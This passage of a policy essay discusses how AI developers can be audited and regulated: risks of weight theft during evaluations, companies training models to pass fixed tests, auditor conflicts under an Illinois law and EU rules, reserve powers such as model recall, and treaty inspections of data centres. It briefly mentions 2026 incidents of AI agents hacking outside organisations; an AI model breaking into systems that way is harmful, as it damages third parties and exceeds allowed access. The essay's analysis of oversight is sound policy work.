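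One objection to regular evaluations is that every visit puts secrets at risk. Suppose each evaluation that involves the weights carries a 0.1% chance of theft. If 30 companies each have one such evaluation a year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is 26%. This is a strong argument against asking for the weights every time, but a weaker one against regular evaluations, because auditors can do much of the work by querying the model through an ordinary connection or reading documents on the company's premises.

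Developers may also learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. If the tests hardly change from year to year, a company can train its model on similar questions and get a good result. Auditors can vary the tests and keep some secret, but they cannot prevent the kind of shift Olken saw in Indonesia, because a company that knows what the auditors look at can take risks in areas they don't examine.

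The Illinois audit also measures a company mostly against the company's own plan, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The law bars financial interests between the two and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The EU rules avoid this because the Commission appoints the experts and reviews their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

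### The case for powers in reserve

A routine audit starts from what the company has disclosed, so an auditor who reads a developer's published plan is unlikely to discover a model being trained in secret. Somebody has to be able to follow up a tip from a whistleblower or another company, and to demand much deeper access than a yearly check would justify.

Some powers are also too disruptive to use regularly. Recalling a model could stop thousands of businesses that have built products on it, including many that did nothing wrong. Keeping such a power in reserve is sensible, and companies may behave better because it exists.

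A developer whose model runs in hospitals and banks may conclude that no regulator would withdraw it because the disruption would be too great, which would weaken the threat of withdrawal. Smaller penalties are more believable, and the EU has several steps between sending a letter and ordering a recall. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no similar intermediate steps for getting into a suspected site. A government must either request a challenge inspection or ask questions and seek consent for access.

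Developers also learn from a regulator's inaction. The incidents of summer 2026 are an early test for the AI Office. It asked questions within weeks of gaining its powers, so companies cannot conclude that it ignores hacking by AI agents. If the answers are insufficient and the office still does not ask for access to the models, other developers may think it less likely that it ever will. Leaving this stronger power unused would not be a sign of weakness if the answers are good and the office publicly explains its reasons.

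The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by saying in advance what will lead to an evaluation. For example, it might announce that an evaluation will follow within 30 days of any incident in which a model breaks into an outside organisation, unless the office publishes reasons for not doing one. An evaluation would then be less of an accusation, because a rule would require it. Companies might become less willing to report incidents, though, so the rule would need heavy penalties for hiding one. Illinois could similarly amend its law to require an extra audit after a serious incident report.

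Routine checks need less access than reserve powers do. For most developers in most years, tests through an ordinary connection and a few days with the company's records would probably be enough. Auditors could wait to seek access to the weights, source code and host computers until there was a serious incident, a credible tip or a refusal to answer questions. Choosing a few developers at random for deeper evaluation would keep auditors in practice, and those developers could truthfully tell their customers that the selection was random.

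A treaty could use the same arrangement for data centres. Inspectors would visit declared ones often, under a quota that each side expected the other to use up, and the sensors would already be in place when a suspicion arose. This would help less with hidden data centres, because governments would still have to decide whether to send inspectors to a site whose existence another government denies.
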